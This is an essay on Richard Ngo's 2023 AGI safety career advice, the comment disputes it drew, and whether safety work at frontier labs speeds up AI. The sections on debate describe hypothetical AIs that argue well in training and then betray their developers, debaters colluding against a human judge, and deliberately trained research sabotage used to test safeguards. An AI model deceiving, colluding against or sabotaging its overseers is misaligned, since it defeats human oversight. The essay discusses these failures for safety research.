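# Richard Ngo's 2023 "AGI safety career advice" and the debate over jobs at AI labs

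## What Ngo advised in 2023

*AGI safety career advice* is an essay that the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted online on 1 May 2023 for people who want to work on making advanced AI safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ngo was then on the governance team at OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Many people who worry about AGI take jobs at these labs in the hope of making it safer. Others think such jobs mainly help the labs build it sooner. Ngo discusses that dispute only briefly. Most of the essay is about how to find work one is good at and which problems are worth the effort.

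The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss alignment (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), and on LessWrong, a larger site about reasoning and AI. On 2 May Ngo also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and they often choose careers on that basis. Ngo assumed his readers already agreed with him that AGI safety was where they could have the most impact on the world, and he did not argue for it.

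Ngo came to AGI safety through LessWrong, which he read at school around 2010. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, interned at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, then spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. He left to start a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, but dropped it after about a year when OpenAI offered him a job in 2021. In a late 2022 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the PhD had given him time and freedom to think. It also meant losing access to the biggest models and to discussions inside the labs.

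### Fit and feedback

Ngo's first piece of advice was to choose work mainly by personal fit, which he defined as a combination of what you are really good at and what you really enjoy. He thought that being a great fit rather than a mediocre one "swamps other differences" in the impact of most pairs of AGI safety jobs.

This advice came out of his own experience at DeepMind. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), Ngo wrote that his engineering job, which involved implementing algorithms, debugging code and scaling up experiments, had not suited him. Even while employed as an engineer, he got more done on the philosophical side of AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had gone through a philosophy PhD programme, replied that he had learned nearly the opposite lesson. He said he had turned out to be suited to things he had never trained for, and would have found this out sooner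 if he had worried less about fit. Ngo welcomed the counterexample and said that advice of this sort was "inherently overfitted to my experience".

The claim is also only about how much a person gets done. If a great fit gets ten times as much done as a mediocre one, they also do ten times the harm in a job that is harmful on balance. So the advice helps people choose among jobs they already believe to be good, but people disagree about whether lab jobs are good.

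Ngo advised people to get fast feedback on their fit by doing a concrete project, instead of more reading, and seeing how quickly they made progress. He said a later sign of fit may be frustration that everyone else is missing the point or doing the work badly. Being excellent seldom feels like excellence, he thought, because your own ability sets your idea of what is normal. A few top researchers who read his draft told him they had never felt this frustration. For someone who is good at something but doesn't enjoy it, he suggested carrying on until even a string of successes brings no excitement, and then probably changing course.

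He also urged readers to start things themselves. He said the field was small, and when something obviously useful did not exist, it was usually because nobody had got around to it. He gave the example of a friend who had held four jobs at four leading alignment organisations, where none of the jobs had existed until she proposed it. He made an exception for outreach and political advocacy, where he feared that overconfident people with little technical knowledge would come to dominate the discussion.

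### How to start in research

Ngo thought mentors were the scarce resource in research. He advised people with little experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI lab. That mentor might well work outside alignment, as most of the best ones did. But because a PhD takes years and AGI might come soon, he thought students should first check that the supervisor would be excited about alignment-relevant work. His 2021 post helps explain the shortage: inexperienced researchers face a steep learning curve and take a lot of effort to supervise. He thought then that for most new graduates, a year or two of research engineering elsewhere was about as valuable as going straight into a safety group.

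Second, he advised people to work hands-on with neural networks, even if they lean towards theory. Many junior researchers wanted to do "conceptual research", thinking about AI risk and possible solutions at a high level. Ngo told them to assume that such work is useless until it "cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they would have to write the code or prove the theorems themselves. He had argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that abstract arguments draw people into alignment, so the field selects for people who like such arguments and underrate how often knowing a technical result in detail changes how one sees a problem.

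He allowed one main exception, threat modeling, which is the study of how AGI might lead to catastrophe. He seems to have qualified this exception later. A reader's comment on the EA Forum copy of the essay quotes an earlier version that exempts threat modeling because "it forces a different type of concreteness". The later text keeps the exception but adds that most threat modeling is not concrete enough to be useful either. This is a strict position for someone best known for conceptual writing, though he had first spent two years doing engineering.

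Ngo wrote that deep learning is shallow compared with physics or mathematics. Newcomers need only first-year undergraduate maths to begin, he said, and coding skill matters much more. He listed courses and guides to the field (MLAB, ARENA, Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, Neel Nanda's guide to interpretability) and also suggested replicating a published paper and trying to improve on it. He warned that most research fails, including whole research directions, and that a few successes account for most of the value. He therefore advised looking hard for the core intuition behind a direction before joining it, since complicated mathematics can hide the lack of one.

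### Which research

Ngo put three research directions at the top. The first was scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Developers train models partly by rewarding good outputs, and this stops working when the outputs are too hard for people to check. In one proposal, called debate, developers train AIs to point out faults in each other's behaviour, so that a person can judge between their arguments without having to find every fault alone. Ngo referred people to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for the theory and to William Saunders and colleagues for experiments with AI-written critiques, the simplest case of debate. He thought people exaggerated the differences between debate and its rivals, and he recommended debate because it was the easiest to reason about. But he said in the interview that at some point the AIs would be making arguments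 about each other that humans could barely follow. He also asked in the essay whether oversight research would simply make AI more capable, and proposed a way to tell.

Ngo next discussed mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to find out how it computes its outputs. He saw it as a way to move machine learning from a "behaviorist" view, which considers only inputs and outputs, to a "cognitivist" one. He divided the research into case studies of particular algorithms inside networks, automated methods for finding or editing what a network represents, and work on superposition. Superposition is the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron, so you learn little from reading a single neuron. Ngo wanted ways to train networks with less superposition.

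The last of his favourites was alignment theory, the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. He was not optimistic about any existing agenda and thought success needed exceptional mathematical skill. But he argued that even partial progress on such a basic question might matter a great deal. He noted that the motions of the stars once seemed unrelated to events on earth, and that nobody could have guessed how much of biology would follow from the beaks of finches.

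Ngo ranked three other areas as important but less central. Evaluations measure how dangerous or misaligned a model is, and he wrote in May 2023 that little had been published on them. He believed they would "live or die by how simple and scalable they are", since their main purpose is to help people make decisions and coordinate. Unrestricted adversarial training looks for inputs on which a misaligned system would misbehave. He expected this to be difficult in principle, because fooling one model with fake data generally takes a much more powerful model. The third area was threat modeling, for which he cited his own 2022 paper among others.

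Ngo also thought newcomers overrated three lines of research. One was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what people want while remaining unsure of it. Stuart Russell defends it in *Human Compatible*, but Ngo objected in the interview that Russell's approach assumes we will understand the systems we build far better than we understand today's large black boxes. The other two were John Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions, which says that different minds would arrive at much the same concepts, and proposals that rely on AI systems caring only about their next step.

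### Governance, and a factor of 3

Ngo divided governance into research, work inside the labs and jobs in government. He said little about government jobs because they were not his area, but he wrote that short master's degrees and policy fellowships are quick ways in and that any formal AI credential helps.

Ngo's main advice to would-be governance researchers was to pick a topic and become the expert on it. He listed 24 topics for which he wanted a world expert and knew of none. They include tamper-evident logging in AI chips, detecting datacenters, preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and identifying which US government body could best regulate large training runs. He thought a newcomer could plausibly advance the frontier on one of these topics within six months, and that broad strategy could wait until they had some detailed knowledge to build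 on.

Ngo also thought people overrated analysis and underrated proposals. Researchers could spend their lives studying the factors that will affect AI governance, he argued, but the field lacked concrete mechanisms. He thought early proposals shouldn't stick too closely to what was politically possible in 2023, because almost nobody understood both how politics works and how strange the approach to AGI would be.

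Ngo ranked plans first, insights second and quantitative models last. He had yet to see a model of a big question, such as when AGI will arrive, that substantively changed his view of which proposals were best. He reasoned that a very successful model might shift his credence in some proposition from 25% to 75%, a factor of 3, while one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another.

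The 3 can't be compared directly with the 10 to 100, because the 3 is a ratio of probabilities and the 10 to 100 is a ratio of good done. To put them on the same scale, we have to work out how the shift in credence affects the choice between plans. Suppose plan A does 12 units of good if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false, while plan B does 4 units if it is false and nothing if it is true. At 25%, both plans have an expected value of 3 (a quarter of 12 for A and three quarters of 4 for B). At 75%, A is worth 9 and B is worth 1, so someone who was about to choose B does nine times better, in expectation, by following the model and choosing A.

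Nine is also the most this shift can be worth if neither plan can do harm, because the odds change by a factor of nine, from 1:3 to 3:1. There is no such limit if a plan can backfire, because the model might show that the favoured plan is worse than doing nothing.

By Ngo's own numbers, an excellent model could be worth almost as much as the low end of his range for plans, though far less than the high end. His ratios also leave out the chance of success. A plan that is a hundred times better helps only if someone can think of it and then recognise that it is better, and recognising that takes some kind of analysis. His other objection to models is stronger. He wrote that even a few free parameters let people fit a model to what they already believed, so models in general rarely persuaded him.

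### What he said about labs

The essay's few remarks on labs are practical. Ngo suggested lab internships as one way to get mentorship. He noted that interpretability is much easier to do outside industry labs than scalable oversight is, which gives people interested in oversight a reason to join one. He also wrote that leading labs are often willing to carry out proposals that "don't strongly trade off against their core capabilities work" (work on making AI systems able to do more), but that proposals usually stall because nobody does the work of implementing them. In his view, telling labs to care more about safety therefore achieves little, while a specific request tends to go well if it comes with the steps it would take and the name of a person who has agreed to lead it.

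Outsiders rarely know enough about how a lab works to write such a request, though Ngo expected a few important exceptions. He added that getting things done inside a large organisation is a separate skill, and that most effective altruists lack it. He had listed this in his 2021 post as a lesson of his early career, writing that he had been "dramatically underrating" the ability to make unusual things happen within bureaucracies.

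Ngo had worked at two of the labs, so his testimony deserves some weight, but he named no proposal that a lab had adopted. His optimism was also limited to proposals that don't trade off directly against capabilities work. Delaying a release or slowing down training does, so his optimism doesn't cover the requests that people worried about the pace of AI would most want to make. The essay never addresses whether joining a lab is good on balance.

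### How the advice has aged

People still advise newcomers to get hands-on. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected what people told her, mostly at an effective altruism conference in Oxford that September, and thought it basically came down to "Do things. Ideally with other people."

The case for coding as the entry requirement looks weaker. In a June 2026 talk to young researchers at Stanford, the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described using the company's model Claude every day to write code, make figures and check for errors. He told his audience to do their own thinking and not to let AI write their first drafts, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk. But Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, warned software engineers that juniors who rely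 on AI tools may never develop the skills to supervise them. Newcomers need much less coding skill to run a first experiment than they did in 2023, but probably about as much to notice that the experiment is broken.

Ngo's advice on PhDs now looks mild. Sohl-Dickstein thought AGI might arrive within three years, and said that a single prompt to a new model could soon overtake a result that took a researcher two years. There are also more ways to find a mentor without doing a PhD. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded programmes for people outside the usual pipelines, most of which state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. But these programmes may accept few of their applicants, and mentors may be as scarce as ever relative to demand.

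It is no longer true that little is published on evaluations. For example, labs publish a report on testing, called a system card, with a model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites section 6.6.4.10 of a new Claude model's system card to show that the model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim at fully decomposing networks into understandable parts, has shifted over the past year towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

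Superposition is the part of Ngo's research list that people now argue about most. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas much earlier work examined what makes the neuron fire. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still do different jobs on different occasions, so this does not show that each neuron has a single meaning. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calling superposition the wrong explanation for the best-known early evidence. He estimated that in one open model roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He offers this as a working hypothesis. *Language Model Circuits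 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using features extracted by a second network trained to separate concepts.

Others are not persuaded. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of one) to keep their predictions nearly intact. Within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total grows about twentyfold. At Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat superposition as a main obstacle. They argue that even a perfect list of a network's concepts would leave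 the connections between those concepts tangled together. A newcomer who takes up Ngo's suggestion today should probably first check how much superposition there is to solve.

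## What readers disputed in the comments

Most readers who commented on *AGI safety career advice* in 2023, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, offered thanks or links, or asked for practical help. Some disagreed with parts of the advice, and Ngo answered several of their objections. The comments contain no sustained argument about whether to join a frontier lab, which people debated in separate posts.

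### Public support or concrete proposals

Peter Park wanted Ngo to treat raising public awareness of AGI's dangers as a separate category of work. He thought a lack of public support was holding governance ideas back. Ngo thought good concrete proposals were scarcer than public support. To the extent that support was lacking too, he wrote, "that will change by default as more powerful AI systems are released".

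Park replied that it might not change in time. He pointed out that some topics on Ngo's own list, such as tracking AI chips worldwide and monitoring datacenters, were probably infeasible in 2023. They might become feasible only once enough people were worried about AGI, and a catastrophe could come first.

Another commenter, Akash, called this disagreement a big crux in AI governance. He wanted more of both kinds of work but was more excited about raising awareness, partly because he thought few people were doing it. He also said he was more sympathetic than others to proposals that need a lot of political will. This probably explains much of the disagreement, since getting governments to halt training runs takes much more public support than getting labs to publish their safety plans.

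In *yanni kyriacos s shortform*, Yanni Kyriacos quotes Akash as having had about 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. Kyriacos thought advocacy might be the easiest way to make progress in AI safety. After sending one email, he got a meeting with Australia's Assistant Minister for Defence and came away with a promise to write to the minister in charge of AI about setting up an AI safety institute. This example could also support Ngo's position, because Kyriacos brought a specific request that the minister could act on.

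Ngo argued that Akash was underestimating how much detail a proposal needs before anyone can gather political will behind it. He said that calling for labs to pass evaluations is not enough, because someone has to describe the evaluations. He cited the March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He thought advances in AI had just produced a huge amount of political will "for free", and that this "deeply flawed" proposal was the best that people worried about AGI could do with it.

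Some people were already working on the details. Erich Grunewald commented that a colleague at the research organisation Rethink Priorities was studying safeguards built into AI chips, while he was studying China's access to computing power after the American export controls. Vasco Grilo asked what Ngo thought of using models to estimate how effective governance plans would be. Ngo had ranked plans above models without addressing this use of modelling.

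Readers on LessWrong also questioned why Ngo was so wary of advocacy. He had written that alignment is unusual because it has far more fans than researchers. One reader said this was normal, since more people read popular physics books than work as physicists. Another answered that few readers of physics books feel a compelling need to get involved. That seems right, but it is as much a reason to train advocates as to discourage them.

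By December 2026, Ngo's forecast about support had partly come true. AI had become far more capable, and California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and one is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. It is also hard to say how much of the support came "by default", because people like Akash were lobbying for it.

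The state laws require fairly little of the labs. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028.

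Ngo's diagnosis fits modest proposals fairly well, since states passed them once someone had written them down. It fits more demanding proposals less well, because bills that would let the government block a model now exist but lack the votes to pass, as Park and Akash would have expected. Ngo could still answer that the bills aren't concrete enough if they leave the regulator to decide what the evaluations should test.

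Ngo later made a related point, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, about laws that would require a lab to submit a safety case, a written argument that its system is safe. He warned that if such a law counts whatever satisfies the regulator as adequate, it could backfire badly under a regulator who isn't very concerned about the most important threats. A law that lists what labs must do is less flexible, but everyone knows what the regulator is supposed to enforce. He also wrote that many policies that safety people had pushed, including some of his own, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance that everyone treats as real. This supports his claim that good proposals were scarce, and also suggests that he had underestimated how hard it was to write one.

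### Whether debate can be trusted

The most technical dispute was about debate, Ngo's preferred form of scalable oversight, in which AIs argue before a human judge and developers reward whichever one the judge prefers. A judge could never check all of a long computer program for safety, but if one debater points to a flaw in a particular line, the judge only has to check that line. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because an equally capable opponent would expose the lie.

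A LessWrong reader separated two claims about debate as an alignment technique. The weaker claim is that debate will work for long enough to help researchers make progress on alignment. The stronger is that it could itself be the basis of a solution, which the reader thought was fairly clearly false. Debate rewards winning, but that doesn't guarantee that training produces AIs that are trying to win. An AI with some other goal might argue well throughout training, then stop when it could gain by doing so. Debaters that are trying to win will say whatever persuades the judge, which will be the truth only if the judge is very hard to fool.

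Someone replied that developers could train one AI to use interpretability tools to show that another was being deceptive. The critic answered that the tools would let an AI expose deception but give it no reason to do so. The proposal therefore assumes that we can already get an AI to do its best at what we ask, which is the problem it was meant to solve. The two AIs might also cooperate against the judge. The critic also did not expect anyone to find a complete definition of deception, so an AI trained to detect it would miss whatever the definition left out.

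Ngo didn't accept the division into two claims. He defined an alignment solution as anything that aligns an AGI capable of solving alignment for its successor, so he thought debate didn't have to work on arbitrarily powerful systems. "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda", he wrote. The critic replied that with debate "we have no idea when our rocket will explode", and advised newcomers not to work on debate but on research that might help predict when it will break.

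Ngo's answer makes the target easier to hit, but I don't think it meets this objection.

His plan works only if there is a range of ability in which an AI can do alignment research but can't yet beat the debate. The critic complained that nobody can say whether that range exists or where it ends.

Joe Collman pressed the same question in a later exchange with Rohin Shah and Fabien Roger (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He asked whether debate could be useful for safely automating alignment research, and said he knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically. He expected debate research to produce something that seems to many people to work before it produced something that does.

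Roger was more optimistic. He argued that even an AI scheming against its developers has to be as convincing as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour. He thought that, with enough practice as a judge, he would reach a much better verdict on a technical topic by hearing two people much smarter than him debate it than by reasoning alone. He also proposed training AIs to sabotage research in a field that resembles alignment, to test whether the safeguards catch them.

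His argument works best where no single mistake is a disaster. If an AI often gives bad answers, the judge will sometimes catch them, and training will correct the problem. But training hardly penalises an AI that betrays its developers once in a million answers, and one betrayal could be disastrous. Roger listed rare failures among the things his test would have to check.

Shah thought debate only had to work until AI made human researchers obsolete, not all the way to superintelligence. He objected that Collman's reasoning would count against almost any alignment work, since some failures always remain. He said the people who put seat belts in cars probably didn't spend long worrying that drivers would become more reckless, and they still made driving safer. Collman accepted that safety work in most fields had reduced risk, but thought AI was different because partial fixes could weaken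 the will to coordinate on stronger measures. Shah thought this risked little, because he put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5% and said it should probably be below 1%.

By the end, Collman and Shah's disagreement had shifted from debate to whether technical work could help without international coordination. Collman thought current technical work was very unlikely to prevent catastrophe unless that coordination was impressive, while Shah thought technical work could reduce the risk even if nobody coordinated. Someone choosing whether to work on debate has to take a view on that question first.

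### Natural abstractions

If John Wentworth is right that different minds would arrive at much the same concepts, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to specify what it should do.

Ngo at first listed Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions among lines of research for which he had seen "compelling critiques" of the "core intuitions" and no compelling defences. A LessWrong reader checked the two critiques he had linked and found that both were fairly positive about the core intuition. One called abstractions an important direction for alignment and said it was good that someone was working on them. The other called the project "a fine dream", which its writer had come to independently at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group working on alignment theory. The reader concluded that natural abstractions might be a better-than-average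 choice for a newcomer.

Ngo replied, "Good point. Will edit." In the current text, he keeps the advice but no longer gives the reason he had stated. He says only that he thinks many newcomers overrate these lines of research, and links to the same critiques.

The advice may still be right. The first critic also complained that Wentworth's results don't discuss how a mind would encode its abstractions, and thought the theory was unlikely to make concepts such as agency much easier to define formally. The second critic had hoped Wentworth would get further than the critic himself had. An attractive idea that an experienced researcher has already tried without success could be a poor first project, particularly for someone following Ngo's advice to look for fast feedback.

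Separately trained neural networks seem to converge somewhat in how they represent the world, which gives Wentworth's view some support. But these networks mostly learn from similar data, much of it written by people, so their convergence is weaker evidence about how a very different mind would think.

### Hands-on work and the shortage of jobs

Lizka, who selected the post for promotion on the EA Forum, asked whether anyone disagreed with Ngo's claim that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or theorems. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said the claim seemed strongly true to him. Lizka remembered hearing someone defend roughly the opposite but couldn't recall the arguments. Ngo expected disagreement from "more rationalist-type people", meaning people from the community around LessWrong, who he thought heavily overestimated conceptual research. Arthur Conmy, another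 interpretability researcher, knew of no writing that directly contradicted Ngo but linked an essay criticising most empirical approaches.

Nobody in that exchange directly defended conceptual work. The critic of debate on LessWrong came closest, since they thought a newcomer could see what was missing from debate without learning the details of how it works.

A later argument was closer to what Ngo had predicted. Ngo wrote that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called Olah's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment". When asked whose work was relevant, Habryka named several people known for conceptual writing, along with Wentworth and the research on debate. But he also named Redwood Research, which runs experiments. He cared more about whether researchers were aiming at alignment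 than about whether their work was conceptual or experimental. Ngo said he would much rather an interpretability team hired someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who cared deeply about AI going well but found the networks dull.

Other commenters wanted to know how to get a job at all. One, about to finish a PhD applying machine learning, asked how to find a full-time position, saying that organisations interested in alignment seemed either tiny, with few openings, or huge and very selective, like OpenAI. Another had quit a job, spent six months learning the skills and become an independent researcher, but suspected that people get more done in organisations. To make up for the lack of colleagues, this commenter role-played an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, sometimes using GPT-4 to play the roles.

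Denis, who had studied FORTRAN at college and had since taken one online course in Python, came closest to discussing work inside labs when he asked Ngo a question. He thought that influencing an AI company would take both experience of large organisations and hands-on knowledge of models, and that few people had both. Ngo answered that organisational skill matters more for influencing labs and coding matters more for alignment research. He added that Denis should worry less about credibility and more about having the skills. Ngo's answer helps someone decide how to prepare for a lab job, but Denis hadn't asked whether taking one would do any good.

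## Whether safety work at a lab speeds up AI

Some people who worry about AGI think even a safety researcher at a frontier lab does more harm than good, because the work helps the lab build AGI sooner and leaves everyone less time to make it safe. That could be true of someone who never joins a capabilities project, because a lot of safety research is dual-use, meaning its results can also make AI more capable or easier to sell.

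### How it could happen

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce higher-scoring ones. In his late 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ngo described RLHF as the main work of OpenAI's alignment team and said it had led to products such as InstructGPT, a version of the company's earlier models that was better at following instructions. A few weeks after the recording, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

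80,000 Hours accepted in its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) that RLHF had arguably sped up the whole field. Models that do what people want attract more customers and investment, and the investment pays for more capable models. But in *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo counted the wide adoption of RLHF in its favour. He hoped oversight research might spread in the same way, for example as a tool against hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Safety techniques only protect people if labs use them, and labs are most likely to use the ones that improve their products.

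Neel Nanda made a similar argument in the comments on Koehler (2024), the EA Forum copy of the updated review. He said he struggled to think of any useful safety work that didn't advance capabilities at all. For instance, honest models are generally more useful to customers, but he thought it would be silly if nobody worked on reducing deception. He suggested asking how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. That seems like the right question, though two people who agree on the ratio could still disagree about whether the safety gain is worth the lost time.

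Safety research might also help labs build models more efficiently. The interviewer asked Ngo whether he wanted machine learning to get closer to general AI sooner or later, and he didn't choose. He said the line between alignment and capabilities research was "a little thinner and blurrier than people used to think", and that interpretability could in theory lead to better architectures or training algorithms. He wanted the field to become a careful science instead of moving fast and breaking things. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued that someone who studies dangerous capabilities inside a lab can give colleagues ideas for building them. Neither Ngo nor Ellen named a case where this had happened, so this route is more speculative than the route through products.

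Yonatan Cale, commenting on the review, thought safety researchers should keep their results private, especially from frontier labs. Nanda replied that the work matters only if labs use it, and that researchers often learn from seeing it used in production. He didn't expect much from safety people who work in secret and reveal their plan at the last minute. Researchers who work elsewhere and publish don't avoid the problem, since labs can read their papers.

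Safety work may also help a lab's reputation. Ellen argued that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. This is safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety work when it mainly serves a company's products or reputation. A reader asked whether 80,000 Hours also improves labs' reputations by recommending them to people who want to do good. One more junior hire must have a tiny effect on a lab's image, but an organisation that advises thousands of people could have a larger effect.

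However, lab employees have resources that outsiders lack. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Even Joe Rogero, who advises everyone against working at a frontier lab, credits labs with a significant share of the world's interpretability research.

A lab also needs someone to apply safety findings. A reader made this point to Rogero, who answered that a lab's capabilities staff could probably apply a "Manual of Flawless Alignment" if outsiders wrote one. But most safety research is nothing like a manual. Ngo had found that proposals at labs usually stall because nobody does the work of implementing them, which suggests that published findings would stall too.

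### Ngo's test

Ngo's essay includes a test for whether oversight research does more than make AI better at its job. The test comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), for which researchers at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw in words. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

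Labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see critiques written by a model. The researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

To compare a model's skills, the researchers measured the quality of the summaries that each skill could deliver:

- **Generation:** the model writes a summary, and that is the result.
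- **Discrimination:** the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique:** the model writes two summaries and criticises both, and people keep the one with the less serious valid criticism.

A model can pick out better work than it usually produces if it is better at discrimination than generation. If it is better at discrimination than critique, it can identify a bad summary without being able to show a person why the summary is bad.

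Ngo called closing the gap between generation and discrimination a "dual-purpose" advance, which could be good or bad depending on your other views. Closing this gap means getting a model to produce work as good as the best it can recognise, which any company selling AI would want. He thought closing the gap between discrimination and critique, by producing correct explanations that people can understand, "should definitely be seen as an alignment advance".

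On the summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique was about as wide for the largest models as for the smallest. Larger models were no better at explaining the flaws they could detect, which supports treating explanation as a separate problem that somebody probably had to work on directly. But the pattern varied by task. When models added six-digit numbers, a program that knew the right answers checked the critiques in place of a person, and choosing answers by their valid critiques gave better results than choosing by the model's own ratings.

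Explanations can also help the model. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models could improve their own summaries when given a good critique. This doesn't weaken Ngo's test much, because the models seemed to do at least as well when they rewrote the summary several times without a critique and kept the best version, so critiques at the time gave a lab little that it couldn't get in some other way.

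A bigger problem is that the explanations are meant to improve training. Saunders and colleagues hoped eventually to use critiques as a better training signal on difficult tasks, and Ngo defined scalable oversight as a way to produce better reward signals. Once people can judge an AI's work on a task, developers can train the AI to do that task well. For example, explanations that help people spot subtle bugs in an AI's code would also help a lab train the AI to write better code.

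So research can pass the test and still speed up AI. Ngo didn't deny this, since he only called the result an alignment advance. The test is useful when so much work is called safety research, because it can show that a project has a safety benefit, but it can't show that the benefit is worth the acceleration. It also doesn't cover interpretability.

It would also be hard to apply where it matters most, on tasks that people can barely judge, because nobody could measure the gap reliably. The researchers relied on people to say which summaries were good, but people miss things. Labelers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries without help and in 78% with critiques.

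### Who should take these jobs

80,000 Hours thinks some lab jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, such as alignment research, writing the lab's safety policies and protecting model weights from theft, but that most jobs at a frontier lab mainly speed up progress towards dangerous systems. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work whose main effect is to speed up that progress, though it allows exceptions. It guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, and says people disagree strongly about which research that is.

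80,000 Hours became more cautious between the 2023 and 2024 versions of its advice. In 2023, it wrote that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could be beneficial. In 2024, it recommended avoiding most jobs outside safety, including sales, operations and HR, unless you trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it.

Three surveys informed the review. For the first, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance capabilities. It published the 11 replies as *Anonymous advice*. The replies disagreed, and one expert saw considerations of comparable size on both sides. Because 80,000 Hours chose the people partly for their known range of views, the replies can't show which view is more common among experts. It describes the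 other two surveys only as follow-ups with people it regards as experts.

One of the 11 experts estimated the harm by reasoning that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more capabilities researcher adds only one part in 6,000. The expert thought that what this person might later do for safety was worth much more. But most conference authors don't work on the most advanced models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Cale quoted under the review, thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier. If the true number is 1,000, the expert's estimate of the harm is six times too low.

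Mowshowitz accepted people doing safety work at a lab if they had checked that it was legitimate and wouldn't in effect become capabilities work. He called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his view of the risk to take a capabilities job there to build a career.

Ellen thinks even technical safety jobs at these labs do net harm. Besides making the dual-use and reputation arguments, Ellen doubts that safety researchers can ever invent general methods of control fast enough to catch up with engineers, who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. If that is right, the work does harm and hardly any good. But Ellen asserts this in only a few lines, so the post will mostly persuade people who already doubt that anyone can control such systems.

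Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed. It listed such jobs because it thought that working in a lab could be the best career step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles". Ellen objected that people click through to the listings without reading the review. Ellen had complained about several listings months earlier, and 80,000 Hours had removed one, for a software engineer. Ellen proposed linking each listing to the review's advice on limiting the harm, which would take almost no effort.

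They also disagreed about whether delay is always good. 80,000 Hours raised the possibility of a hardware overhang, where researchers slow down while the world keeps making more chips, so progress could be faster and more dangerous when it resumes. Ellen asked why chip supply would keep growing if AI companies weren't buying, given that their orders had caused the shortage. This seems like a good objection to the simple version of the argument, though chipmakers have other customers.

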